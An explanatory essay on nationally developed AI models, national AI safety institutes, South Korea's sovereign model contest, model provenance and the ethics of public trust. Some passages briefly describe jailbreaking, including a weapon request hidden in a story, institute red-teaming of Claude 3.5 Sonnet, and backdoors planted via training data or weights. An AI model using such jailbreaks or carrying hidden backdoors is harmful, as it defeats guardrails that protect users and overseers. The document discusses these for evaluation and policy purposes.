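# Building trust in nationally developed AI systems: guardrails, governance and national AI safety institutes

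## National AI models and national AI safety institutes

A national AI model is an artificial intelligence model built mainly by organisations in one country, usually with government funding, computing power or purchasing. People dispute how much foreign technology a national model can contain. Most are large language models, the type of system that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT. Since late 2023, many of the same governments have set up national AI safety institutes, which are state-backed bodies that test advanced AI models and develop methods for testing them. Sometimes a single policy covers both. On 30 January 2025, for example, India's minister for electronics and information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a "safe & secure indigenous AI model" and announced an AI safety institute at the same event, according to the Press Information Bureau's *With robust and high end Common computing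 facility in place* (2025).

### How developers make and test a language model

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers called weights, or parameters. Developers start the weights at random values and have the model predict each next token in a vast collection of text. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. This stage, called pre-training, has traditionally taken most of the computing power and most of the money. Through it, the model learns grammar, many facts and whatever slant its texts had. The resulting model is good at continuing text but not yet at answering people, and may respond to a question with more questions.

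So developers train the model further through instruction tuning, using examples of requests paired with good answers until the model answers in the same manner. They also add safety examples, such as dangerous requests paired with refusals. This training takes far less text than pre-training, so a team with a modest budget can skip that expensive stage and start from somebody else's weights.

Singapore has both trained models from scratch and adapted a foreign one. Its government put roughly $52 million into SEA-LION, a family of models for 11 Southeast Asian languages. According to Chavez's *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (2024), the team pre-trained its first models from scratch on 980 billion tokens. For the second version, it continued pre-training Llama 3, a model from the American company Meta, on text in the region's languages and then tuned it to follow instructions in them.

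The team could do this because Llama 3 has open weights. Meta publishes the numbers that make up the model, and anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines and alter it. A closed model stays on its owner's servers, where users send text and get answers back. The owner can change or withdraw the model.

Developers and outside testers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule, such as a thousand exam questions scored by the share the model gets right. The resulting ranking holds only for what the items cover. Chavez reports that GPT-4, OpenAI's best public model at the time, did much better overall than the first SEA-LION models, but that SEA-LION was better at recognising the emotional tone of text in Southeast Asian languages. Buyers in Jakarta and London could reasonably pick different models based on those results.

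Red teaming is less orderly, because testers try to make a system fail and change their approach as they learn what works. They often use jailbreaks, which are inputs written to get a model past its guardrails, the technical measures that keep it from producing or doing certain things. A tester might hide a request for weapon instructions inside a short story. In November 2024 the British and American institutes tried jailbreaks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the American company Anthropic, and obtained "answers that should have been prevented", according to Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* Red teaming can prove that a weakness exists, but failed attacks are little proof that a model is safe, since the next attacker may be more inventive.

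### Why governments want their own models

A government outside the United States that wanted only the strongest model would buy access to one. As of December 2026, the strongest public models are American, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind. A national model from any other country therefore competes with better models, some of which are free to download.

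Resources account for much of the gap between national models and the most advanced ones. By Chavez's figures, GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters when the largest of Singapore's first models had 7 billion, and OpenAI had trained it on about 13 times as much text. Chatham House, a London think tank that reviewed national AI strategies, concluded that only the United States and China seek to dominate the most advanced systems. Other countries choose narrower aims, and Chatham House judged a fully home-grown capability economically and practically unrealistic for Britain.

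Governments' most common stated aim is to protect their languages, which models trained mainly on English may handle poorly. Language is also closely tied to culture. In 2023 Taiwan's national academy, Academia Sinica, released a trial version of a model for traditional Chinese text. When users asked for the date of National Day, it gave 1 October, which is China's National Day, not Taiwan's. The developers blamed unexpected uses and such models' tendency to make things up; Chavez thinks that training data from China probably made matters worse. Advocates of national models can cite the episode as a reason to build them with local data. But a national academy built this model, so having a domestic developer evidently does not guarantee a domestic point of view.

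Control of data is a separate worry, and it depends on the company that runs a model at least as much as on the model itself. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can compel companies headquartered in the United States to hand over data, including data stored abroad. Chatham House found growing concern about this even among American allies, and a Canadian government white paper of November 2025 warned of the risk to Canada's control over data on its own soil. Moving the servers home does not remove the problem if an American company still operates them. Running an open-weight model on domestic servers under a domestic operator might remove it, and would not require a national model. At the event where he promised an Indian model, Vaishnaw also said that India could host the Chinese model DeepSeek on Indian servers after security checks. That would keep Indian users' text in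 India, though it would not change how DeepSeek's developers had trained the model.

Some governments also fear losing access to foreign models. Australia's national science agency has suggested that the country might need its own models if foreign ones were "made too costly, inaccessible or abruptly changed in some way". Partly for this reason, national projects tend to publish their weights, which gives local firms a substitute that no foreign supplier can withdraw. All seven government-backed projects that Chavez tabulated in 2024 had opened their models or intended to. Publishing weights can also extend a country's influence by encouraging foreigners to rely on its models. Spain wants its model to strengthen ties with Latin America, and the United Arab Emirates has launched a $300 million foundation, partly to support the adaptation of its Falcon models around the world.

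The last motive is industrial policy: a national model may attract engineers and investment, and the computing centres built for it can serve local companies. The mixture differs a good deal from country to country:

- South Korea announced a $75 billion investment in June 2025, and its lead strategist wants "full-stack" sovereignty, in which no critical part of an AI system depends on a foreign company or government.
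- Japan puts productivity first, since its working population is shrinking, while the documentation of its Fugaku-LLM project adds the goal of a model that does not rely on foreign technology.
- India stresses its many languages and its public services, and it subsidises computing, so that an hour on a specialised AI chip costs developers less than 100 rupees against the $2.50 to $3 that the ministry gives as the global price.
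- Switzerland's Apertus is a fully open public model, which its makers designed for outside auditing and for use in many languages.

Chavez, writing in 2024, was unsure how much these efforts would achieve and even, in some cases, how genuine they were.

### The safety institutes and their new names

Britain opened the first institute on 2 November 2023, as the first international AI safety summit ended at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* said it would test emerging types of AI. Its founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), argued that a state should do this work because most evaluations of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that made them, and nobody outside could verify the results. It added that some tests require very sensitive knowledge, about weapons for example, which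 only governments hold. Under the paper's terms, the institute would not be a regulator, would take no responsibility for decisions to release a model, and would not designate any system as "safe".

Sources disagree on whether the American institute began in November 2023 or February 2024. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, announced the institute in November 2023, and that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named its leaders on 7 February 2024. Japan's institute opened a week later, on 14 February, inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, an existing public agency, according to *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024) from METI, the Japanese economy ministry.

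Other countries followed over the next two years, not all of them with new organisations. In May 2024, Singapore gave the role to the Digital Trust Centre, an existing body at Nanyang Technological University, according to Sengupta's review *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure* (2026). Canada launched its institute on 12 November 2024 (Government of Canada, *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2024), and South Korea's started the same month. India announced its institute on 30 January 2025. A day later France inaugurated INESIA, which brings together four existing public bodies, including the measurement laboratory LNE (2025). Australia announced its institute in November 2025 and had it running on 2 June 2026. Most of these bodies cannot compel anyone, unlike the European Union's AI Office, which does similar testing and also enforces the AI Act. Most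 also cooperate through an international network.

National AI safety institutes differ greatly in size. Japan's had about 30 staff in March 2026 and planned to reach about 60, according to its director, Akiko Murakami (Murakami (村上, 2026), in *JAI-Trust*). The prime minister had asked for 200 in December 2025, to match Britain.

By then the two oldest institutes had new names. On 14 February 2025 Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, put weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse at the centre of the institute's work and said it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The 2023 founding paper had made societal impacts, including biased outputs and systemic discrimination, one of four areas for early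 evaluations. Kyle maintained that the work would not change, and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Sengupta sees a move away from broader societal impacts, and the two documents are hard to read any other way. Concern about AI escaping human control remained. Ten days after the renaming, a ministerial statement, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), warned of risks from "the models themselves" and promised that the institute would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed".

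The United States went further on 3 June 2025, when Raimondo's successor, Howard Lutnick, replaced the US AI Safety Institute with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that national security had long been a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. CAISI still tests models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, under voluntary agreements with their developers. Its tasks also include searching adversaries' AI systems for backdoors (hidden ways in), protecting American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and helping to ensure American dominance of international AI standards. *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not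 semantics* (Carvao, 2025) described the change as a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. That description may give too little weight to the testing that remained, but foreign governments reading a CAISI evaluation now know that CAISI is also responsible for defending American industry.

### What reliance would have to rest on

Other governments also want more from their institutes than test results. British ministers expected the renamed institute to "boost public confidence in AI and drive its uptake", and LNE calls public trust fundamental to the widespread adoption of AI. Murakami says her institute's purpose is to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Australia's AI Safety Institute aims to shape AI development and governance "in Australia's interests". When it opened, the responsible assistant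 minister, Andrew Charlton, cited a survey in which 36% of Australians said they trusted AI and 78% were concerned about its possible harms. He warned that low trust could slow adoption and investment, as Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption* reports.

A government can raise a figure like that 36% without improving any model. People may trust a poor system because of good publicity, or still distrust a sound one, so the survey does not show whether relying on any particular model is justified.

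Citizens can usually vote out the government that paid for a model and take a complaint to their own courts, but they are also the people that government most wants to persuade. Foreign users have neither remedy, and they have to consider which country's laws apply to their data. Vaishnaw reassured both groups that India is "a trusted nation among the comity of nations" and will therefore emerge as a reliable source of AI. His claim is about India's reputation, so it leaves open what someone would need to know about the model itself, its makers and its testers before an Indian farmer or a hospital in Nairobi could justifiably rely on its advice.

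## What makes an AI model nationally developed

Developers assemble a language model from parts that can come from different countries, so it can be domestic in some respects and foreign in others. Seven of these parts, or layers, matter to someone deciding whether to rely on the model.

| Layer | What it is | Possible trouble if it is foreign |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers the model learned in training | They may carry slants or hidden behaviours from someone else's training |
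| Training data | The text, images and sound it learned from | Local knowledge may be thin, or another country's point of view dominant |
| Architecture and code | The design of the model, and the programs that train and run it | A licence may restrict their use, and code may contain flaws |
| Chips | The processors that do the calculations | Export controls can delay or stop supply |
| Cloud | The data centres and the company that operates them | The operator may see users' data or cut off service |
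| Owner | The organisation that controls the model | It may change the terms or sell the model |
| Governing law | The laws that bind the owner and the operator | A foreign court may order them to hand over data |

Governments have not agreed on how many of these layers must be domestic. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) calls self-sufficiency in AI practically impossible. It surveys products that companies market as "sovereign" AI and finds that smaller firms around the world mostly build theirs on foreign technology. Chips are especially hard to replace. By June 2026 the American chip designer Nvidia had led or supported the building of AI data centres in 25 countries. American export controls on Nvidia's chips delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

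Requiring all seven layers to be domestic would therefore exclude almost every national model, while a very loose definition would let a company give a Chinese model a Korean name and collect a subsidy for it. South Korea's government had to choose a definition between these extremes because it was about to hand out chips and money.

### South Korea's contest

South Korea's science ministry launched its Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project in June 2025. Foundation models are large general-purpose models that others can adapt to particular uses. The ministry wanted Korean foundation models that reached at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. According to the research newsletter SemiAnalysis, 15 groups entered, and the ministry planned to assess the chosen teams every six months, eliminate the losers and give their resources to the remaining teams.

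In August 2025 the ministry picked five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. It promised them support worth a combined 200 billion won, including data from the National Archives and the national statistics office, according to The Korea Times in *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project*. Naver's team included an American start-up, Twelve Labs, so teams could evidently have foreign members.

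Under a stricter rule for the models themselves, teams had to develop them in Korea from design through pre-training, and a foreign model with some Korean fine-tuning did not qualify, according to Finejin's *Korea's indigenous AI model project faces debate over use of open-source components*. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* gives the criteria for originality that the ministry set out at the first assessment. The technical criteria required a team to train its model from scratch with its own architecture, data and training process, though it could use open-source tools. Under the policy and ethical criteria, no outside licence could limit control of the model, and the team had to disclose what it had borrowed.

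### Why the ministry ruled out Naver Cloud

On 15 January 2026 the ministry cut Naver Cloud and NC AI. Naver Cloud had failed the technical requirement because of its encoders, the components that turn pictures or sound into numbers a language model can process. Its model needed them because it handled video and sound as well as text. Encoders have their own weights, and Naver had taken those for its video and audio encoders from an existing open model and left them frozen, so its own training never changed them. Finejin reports that Naver acknowledged using the vision encoder and weights of Qwen 2.5-VL, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

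The second vice minister for science, Ryu Je-myung, defended the decision at a briefing reproduced in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026). Ryu accepted that developers commonly use outside encoders, but objected that Naver had used the weights unchanged. Naver could have kept the borrowed design if it had reset the weights to fresh starting values and trained them itself on data it had secured. Licensing was not an issue, since the encoders came free of restrictions. After the dispute began, Naver said that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed part was a small share of the system. By then the ministry had finished its assessment, and it did not take this into account. Naver accepted the result and declined to reapply.

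Ryu's stated reason was that teams should not be "free-riding on someone else's training experience". This argument is about Korean engineers' skills and makes sense for an industrial programme, but it has little to do with whether the encoder was safe. Running Alibaba's weights on Naver's own machines would not send anyone's pictures to Alibaba. Naver's model could have inherited Alibaba's errors in reading images, but the ministry did not exclude Naver for any such error.

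Two other teams faced accusations of copying. Ko Seok-hyun, head of a Korean AI start-up, alleged on the code-sharing site GitHub that Upstage's Solar Open 100B was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from China's Zhipu AI. Upstage held a public verification and Ko apologised, Digital Today reports. Critics also noticed similarities between SK Telecom's A.X K1 and a model from China's DeepSeek. SK Telecom replied that the similarities were in the code that runs the model and didn't bear on whether the team had trained it from scratch. After checking the technical reports, the ministry concluded that both teams had designed their models and trained the weights themselves. Its experts faulted how both teams had credited other people's work, but treated this as an ethical shortcoming and let them continue.

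The ministry was thus strict about weights but fairly relaxed about code and architecture, whatever its written criteria required. None of the five original teams presented an entirely independent design, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Independent K-Architecture Is Not Easy*. Some in the industry thought public money should fund a truly Korean architecture. Others replied that latecomers could not realistically invent one when proven American and Chinese designs were freely available.

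The rule did not cover chips either. The ministry's support consists largely of Nvidia B200 processors, about 1,000 per team in the second half of 2026. Upstage also works with FuriosaAI, a Korean chipmaker. The Asia Business Daily's *Can the Four Dokpamo Challengers Overcome Originality Controversy and Surge Ahead?* reports that SK Telecom collaborated with Nvidia on training data, infrastructure and software frameworks for its second model. A model can evidently pass South Korea's test of independence with American help at several layers.

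### How the contest scored its models

In both rounds, a team could earn 40 points from benchmarks, 35 from a panel of ten outside experts and 25 from people who tried the models. The experts read technical reports, and in the first round they also examined training logs, the records software generates during training. In January, 49 AI specialists, including start-up founders, awarded all 25 user points. In August, the ministry let 185 members of the public, chosen at random within quotas for age and gender, award 10 of those points.

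Motif Technologies, a start-up, had filled the place left vacant in January. The ministry made another cut on 18 August 2026. Officials at first withheld the teams' scores, then released them in full on 27 August after Motif asked for them. *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round* (Kim, 2026) lists them. The second column below gives each model's score on the Artificial Analysis index, an international benchmark that accounted for 25 of the 40 benchmark points.

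| Team | Artificial Analysis index | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 35.0 | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 37.4 | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 31.0 | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif Technologies | 47.4 | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif had the best benchmark results by a clear margin. It had also developed its own architecture, its own tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and some of the low-level software, according to Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026), so it had a good claim to be the most independent of the four. It was eliminated because of its scores from users. On benchmark and expert scores alone, Motif would have finished a tenth of a point behind Upstage, and LG would have been eliminated instead. Motif objected that famous brands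 may have swayed users who knew which company had made each model. The ministry replied that it had settled the criteria with all four teams and that none had objected (Kim, *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses 'Fairness' of Dokpamo Evaluation*, 2026), but that agreement does not rule out the bias Motif described.

Safety was a small part of these evaluations. *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두* (Seo [서], 2026) lists the nine tests in the Artificial Analysis index, which cover professional tasks, banking, coding, science, factual knowledge and long documents. One checks for made-up facts, but none tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests. In January, the other benchmark, from South Korea's National Information Society Agency, was worth 10 points and covered safety along with mathematics, reasoning, reliability and long texts.

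By August the agency's benchmark was worth 15 points out of 100. Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026) lists seven areas, one of them safety. Kim lists eight, including both "safety" and "social safety". With equal weights, safety would have been worth between 2 and 4 points. The weights were probably unequal, because Upstage had a higher raw total than SK Telecom but received fewer points. The experts may also have given credit for safety, since the ministry praised LG's model for reliability and risk management. Still, a team could fail outright on independence, as Naver had, and the published criteria include no such minimum for safety.

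### The gap in August 2026 and the plans since

Motif's 47 was the highest score of any model from outside the United States and China. Money Today's *Second round of the extended match* lists the leading models' scores as 63 for Anthropic's Claude Opus, 62 for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 61 for OpenAI's GPT 5.6. According to the government, a model needed more than 57 to meet the 95% goal. Upstage had the highest score of the three teams still in the contest, at 37. Ryu maintained that the gap had narrowed since the first round, but at the same briefing the ministry raised the possibility of concentrating its support on a single large model.

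By late September newspapers were reporting that the government might abandon the project. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, denied it, and the ministry now expects to choose two finalists in February 2027. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* that the ministry will also start a separate programme in March 2027 to build a more powerful model. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubted that both programmes could last, since companies and public bodies would probably prefer the stronger model once it existed.

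The new programme for South Korea's most ambitious national model has a budget of 4.7 trillion won, about $3.5 billion, and aims to compete with the leading Chinese open models. Some 3.9 trillion won of the budget is for 10,000 Nvidia chips, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, so more than four-fifths of the money would go on American hardware. Ownership is also unsettled. In October, Ryu said that the ministry had not yet seriously considered whether to admit foreign investors, in an interview published by An (안, 2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진*. In November, President Lee Jae Myung included the 4.7 trillion won in the 2027 budget, as Stan (2026) reports in *'We will invest 21.3 trillion won'*.

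### Models from India and Japan

India's developers have used the word "sovereign" more freely. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the Bengaluru company Sarvam AI presented two models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. The government had selected Sarvam for support under its IndiaAI Mission the year before. ETV Bharat's *Sarvam AI And BharatGen Unveil Their Latest AI Models* (2026) describes both models as completely trained in India. That description covers where the computing happened, but not whose chips Sarvam used or where it got the 16 trillion tokens on which it pre-trained the smaller model.

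BharatGen launched Param2, a 17-billion-parameter model for Indian languages, at the same summit. It developed the model with Nvidia, and the whole training process ran on Nvidia's commercial software. BharatGen's chief executive, Rishi Bal, nevertheless called the project "a truly sovereign AI initiative". That description is defensible if sovereignty means that Indians decide what the model learns and who may use it, but much harder to defend if it means that India could build the next version without an American supplier. South Korea's rule would not have settled the question, because it permits outside tools and concerns how a team obtains its weights.

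Japan's LLM-jp-4 stands out for how much of it outsiders can check. The National Institute of Informatics, a public research body, trained these models from scratch on about 11.7 trillion tokens. It published the training corpus, the tokenizer and the development recipe along with the weights, under a licence that allows commercial use. Outsiders can search the corpus to see, for example, which texts about Japan's wartime history the models were trained on. The institute's project summary, *日本語に強い大規模言語モデルの構築およびチューニング並びに透明性・信頼性の確保に向けた研究開発*, reports scores of 7.54 and 7.82 for two of the models on a Japanese conversation benchmark, against 7.29 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. GPT-4o was an old model by then, so the result does not show that LLM-jp-4 is near the leading models.

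### What provenance tells a user

Provenance is the record of where a model's weights, data, code and computing power came from. Some records are easier for others to verify than others. For Sarvam's models, the public had an announcement. In South Korea, ten experts saw technical reports and training logs that ordinary users did not. Japan's institute let anyone inspect the materials. Even a good record depends on honest entries, and the evidence against Naver came from its own technical report. Punishing teams for what they disclose gives later teams a reason to disclose less, unless assessors can detect borrowed weights independently.

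Even a complete and honest record would describe how people made the model, but safety depends on how the model behaves. How a model is made is only loosely connected to how it behaves, and three mixed cases show where the connection holds.

Suppose a Korean hospital takes a Chinese open-weight model and fine-tunes it on Korean medical texts. According to Seo (서, 2026), in *배경훈 부총리 "독파모 계속된다…프론티어 AI에도 도전"*, Deputy Prime Minister Bae has acknowledged that many workplaces in South Korea still use Chinese open-weight models. Since fine-tuning only adjusts the foreign weights, the hospital can infer that most of the model's knowledge came from the Chinese developer, as did its slants and perhaps any hidden behaviour. It can look up tests of the original model and check its own version first for the weaknesses reported. If it runs the model on its own machines, it can also infer that the developer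 cannot withdraw its copy.

Further training can weaken a model's refusals even when the new text is harmless and nobody intended the change, so a good safety result for the original model does not show that the guardrails still work in the hospital's version. Few developers of open-weight models publish their pre-training data, so the record would probably document the Korean fine-tuning well but not the much larger Chinese stage.

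In the second case, a team trains its own weights from random starting values but uses text that a foreign model wrote. Developers call this distillation when the aim is to pass on the foreign model's abilities. This avoids Naver's problem because the team borrows no weights. It is less clear whether the team would meet the rest of South Korea's rule. Ryu wanted teams to use data they had secured independently, and a team might argue that paying for a foreign model's answers counts. Synthetic text is now common in training. For LLM-jp-4's instruction tuning, the Japanese institute generated 5.4 billion tokens of examples from about 1.3 million instructions. Its summary does not name the model that produced them, so a user would have to check the published recipe.

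When a domestic model is trained from scratch on a foreign model's answers, the user can rule out a backdoor copied from the foreign weights. Most other risks remain. The domestic model may pick up the foreign model's factual errors, political slant and habits of refusal. If the foreign model avoids questions about Taiwan, the domestic one may learn to avoid them too. It may also learn to refuse requests for weapon instructions, but examples of refusals do not prove that it will refuse a request worded in a new way. Somebody could also plant a backdoor through the training text. A certificate that the weights are entirely domestic would be accurate but would not cover these risks. Published training data is more useful, because testers can search it for sensitive topics and see which answers the model learned to imitate.

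The third case is a domestically trained model hosted on a foreign company's cloud. The weights, data and owner are all domestic, but the cloud operator is subject to another country's courts. Cloud companies have tried to reduce this legal risk. Microsoft lets customers of one service keep their encryption keys outside its cloud, so that it cannot read their stored data. Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business have also promised to fight in court any order to suspend their European services, and to pay compensation if they disclose data in breach of European law. Meinhardt and colleagues take these promises as an implicit admission that American jurisdiction still applies. This seems right, because the companies would have no reason to offer compensation if American law could not compel them to disclose data.

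The location of the servers has almost no bearing on the model's answers. The same weights will give the same sort of medical advice in Seoul or in Virginia, and will be equally easy to jailbreak. From the location, a user can infer who might read the questions, which courts could demand them and who could switch the service off. How likely any of that is depends on politics and contracts, which a provenance record does not cover. An operator with enough access might also replace the weights or change the filters around them. To guard against replaced weights, the model's owner can publish a digital fingerprint of the approved ones, which an auditor with access to the servers can compare with the files in use.

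## Trust, trustworthiness and the origin of a model

A provenance record can show who made a model, but users still have to decide whether to trust those people, and with what. Philosophers usually treat trust as a relation with three parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust* gives Annette Baier's version as "A trusts B with valued item C". A farmer might trust a ministry's chatbot to identify a crop disease but not to keep information about unpaid taxes private. The question "Do you trust the national model?" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a task.

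### Trusting people and relying on machines

Baier also separated trust from reliance. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), she wrote that trusting "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Her example was the philosopher Immanuel Kant, whose daily habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If Kant had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them but not let them down, because he had never agreed to keep time for them. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that most later philosophers ignore Baier's middle category, being let down. The category is useful for AI because a company whose chatbot makes an honest mistake about a medicine lets its users down, while one that secretly passes their conversations to the police betrays them.

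Users rely on the chatbot much as Kant's neighbours relied on his daily walk to set their clocks. The chatbot has made them no promise, and when it gives a wrong dose they will blame the company that sold it as a medical adviser, or the ministry that recommended it. Strictly speaking, then, people rely on a model and trust the developers, operators, officials and testers behind it.

The political scientist Russell Hardin, in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), treated trust mainly as a judgement about incentives: people trust someone when they believe that person has an incentive to look after their interests, usually because he or she wants the relationship to continue. A company that would lose its customers after a leak has such an incentive. A developer whose main customer is a ministry has an incentive to please the ministry, whose priorities may differ from the public's. Hardin doubted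 that most citizens know enough about their officials to trust them in this sense.

Trustworthiness is a property of the person or thing people rely on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives competence and willingness to do the thing in question as clear conditions for a trustworthy person. Benchmarks and red teaming measure parts of a model's competence. Nobody has a comparable test for its makers' willingness, so people often judge that by the country the makers come from.

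According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who monitor and constrain others may rely on them but do not trust them. A safety institute that tests a model thoroughly would let people rely on its developer without trusting the developer, but they would then have to trust the institute.

### Why more trust can do harm

In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the British philosopher Onora O'Neill calls for "more trust in the trustworthy" and a refusal to trust anyone else. She points out that the people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff had too much trust. Ministers, by contrast, often talk about raising public trust as if more were always better.

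A publicity campaign that raises trust in a model without improving it could hurt people. Suppose a model gives farmers 100 answers about pesticide doses and 10 are wrong. If the farmers check half of the answers with an expert, they will catch about 5 of the errors and act on the other 5. If a campaign persuades them to check only one answer in ten, they will catch about 1 error and act on the other 9. Too little trust can also do harm, since farmers who ignore a sound model lose its help.

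If a model failed citizens whom the government had encouraged to trust it, the government would bear some of the blame. Baier (1994), in *The possibility of sustaining trust*, called it uncontroversial that betraying trust one has encouraged is a grave moral wrong. A minister who urges citizens to rely on a model has encouraged their trust, and so owes them more than a minister who only funded the model. The prospect of faster adoption may give the minister a good reason to want citizens' trust, but it is not evidence that the model is trustworthy.

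Targets could make this worse. O'Neill, discussing universities in Times Higher Education's *Onora O’Neill*, said that metrics "create perverse incentives". A ministry with a target for public trust would be tempted to spend on advertising, which is cheaper than fixing a model. Publishing more documents may not help much because, as the essay *Which comes first* argues, many people will not find or understand them. Its example of better evidence is a shop that takes back unwanted goods with no questions asked. The equivalent for a national model might be a promise to compensate farmers for losses caused by bad advice. Such a promise would be very expensive if the model were poor, so making it would be real evidence of the government's confidence.

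Many people use AI without trusting it. In a survey that Sengupta cites, 66% of respondents used AI with some regularity, but only 46% were willing to trust it. In an Australian survey, 36% said they trusted AI. Neither survey compared domestic models with foreign ones, so we cannot tell from them whether people trust domestic AI more. Researchers could test this by showing people identical answers labelled with different countries of origin.

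### The argument for a home-built model

Whatever the public believes, a domestic model might really deserve more trust. Jain and Thakur make this case in a 2026 white paper from the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser to the Government of India, which does not present it as formal policy. They argue that India can build AI that is "less biased, trustworthy, and locally relevant" if it trains its own models on more diverse data and governs them through national frameworks. Set out step by step, the argument runs roughly like this:

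1. The maker of a home-built model answers to national law.
2. That law requires the right things, and somebody enforces it.
3. Local data makes the model serve local people better.
4. So citizens have more reason to rely on it than on a foreign model.

National authorities can enforce rules more easily against a domestic company, since they can question its staff and seize its assets. They also have power over foreign companies that want local customers. Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026) describes two cases. Italy's competition authority investigated DeepSeek for allegedly failing to warn users that its answers might be false, and closed the case after the company accepted binding commitments. In South Korea, new downloads of the DeepSeek app stopped in February 2025 after the company admitted neglecting some data protection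 rules, and resumed at the end of April. But authorities can be less willing to act against a domestic company, because a government that has spent heavily on a national champion may not want to fine it.

Legal requirements vary by country. Jain and Thakur acknowledge that India's AI Governance Guidelines of 2025 are not an "AI law", and say that regulators in each sector could turn them into specific duties. India's data protection act does bind developers who use personal data, but a company could obey it fully and still give farmers bad advice.

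The case for local data is stronger. Indians often mix Hindi and English in one sentence or type Indian languages in Latin letters, and Jain and Thakur note that global benchmarks rarely test for either habit. A model trained on plenty of such text will probably handle their messages better. It may not be less biased, because Indian texts contain Indian prejudices. Sengupta lists caste bias among the documented harms of language models, and adding more Indian text without filtering it could make that bias worse. Developers can also add local data to a foreign open-weight model, as Singaporean developers did with Llama 3, so this is an argument for local data more than for a local developer.

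Even if all of this went well, the best choice of model would depend on the task. Someone asking about a drug dose has most reason to use the model that is most often right, which may well be foreign, while someone describing their debts may care more about who can read the conversation. Jain and Thakur hope that small models specialised for fields such as farming and health can be highly accurate on local tasks. Where these models succeed, citizens would not have to choose between accuracy and local control.

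### Closeness to the state as a reason for distrust

A government with enough power over a developer to make it protect citizens can also use that power to spy on them. Chatham House warned that states could use sovereign AI to automate repression and surveillance. Ray (2025) insists in the Atlantic Council brief *Sovereign remedies* that sovereign AI "must not be conflated with individual rights", because sovereignty belongs to states, not to individuals or communities. A journalist investigating a ministry might sensibly prefer a foreign chatbot because the ministry cannot easily give orders to its operator.

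Citizens notice when a government blocks a foreign model, but they may never learn that an official has asked a domestic developer to soften its model's answers about a scandal. This difference matters even if, as defenders of national models can argue, a foreign model gives little protection against a determined censor, who can block it. ChatGPT, for example, does not operate in China.

Another reply is that courts, elections and a free press restrain the state in a democracy. How reassuring this is varies by country. It also makes trust in the model depend on trust in the government. Ray accordingly expects the prospects of sovereign AI to depend partly on whether people see their governments "as legitimate arbiters of people's interests".

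Openness is a better answer because critics of the government do not have to take its word. When a developer publishes a model's weights and training texts, as Japan's National Institute of Informatics did, outsiders can check the texts for missing topics and compare the published model's answers with those of the official chatbot. A difference might reveal a filter that the operator added later.

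### The same tie seen from abroad

Foreign users tend to worry when a developer obeys its own government. They may fear that the government will demand their data or shape the model's answers, that the model contains hidden behaviour, or that someone will cut off their access to it. Both Chinese and American models have given them cause for concern since 2025.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, attracted worldwide attention in January 2025 with a cheap model that it said rivalled ChatGPT. Governments began to restrict it within weeks.

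| Place | Date | What the authorities did |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | January 2025 | Blocked the app, citing a lack of information about its use of personal data |
| Australia | February 2025 | Banned it from federal government devices |
| Taiwan | February 2025 | Banned government departments from using it |
| Germany | June 2025 | Asked Apple and Google to remove the app from their stores |
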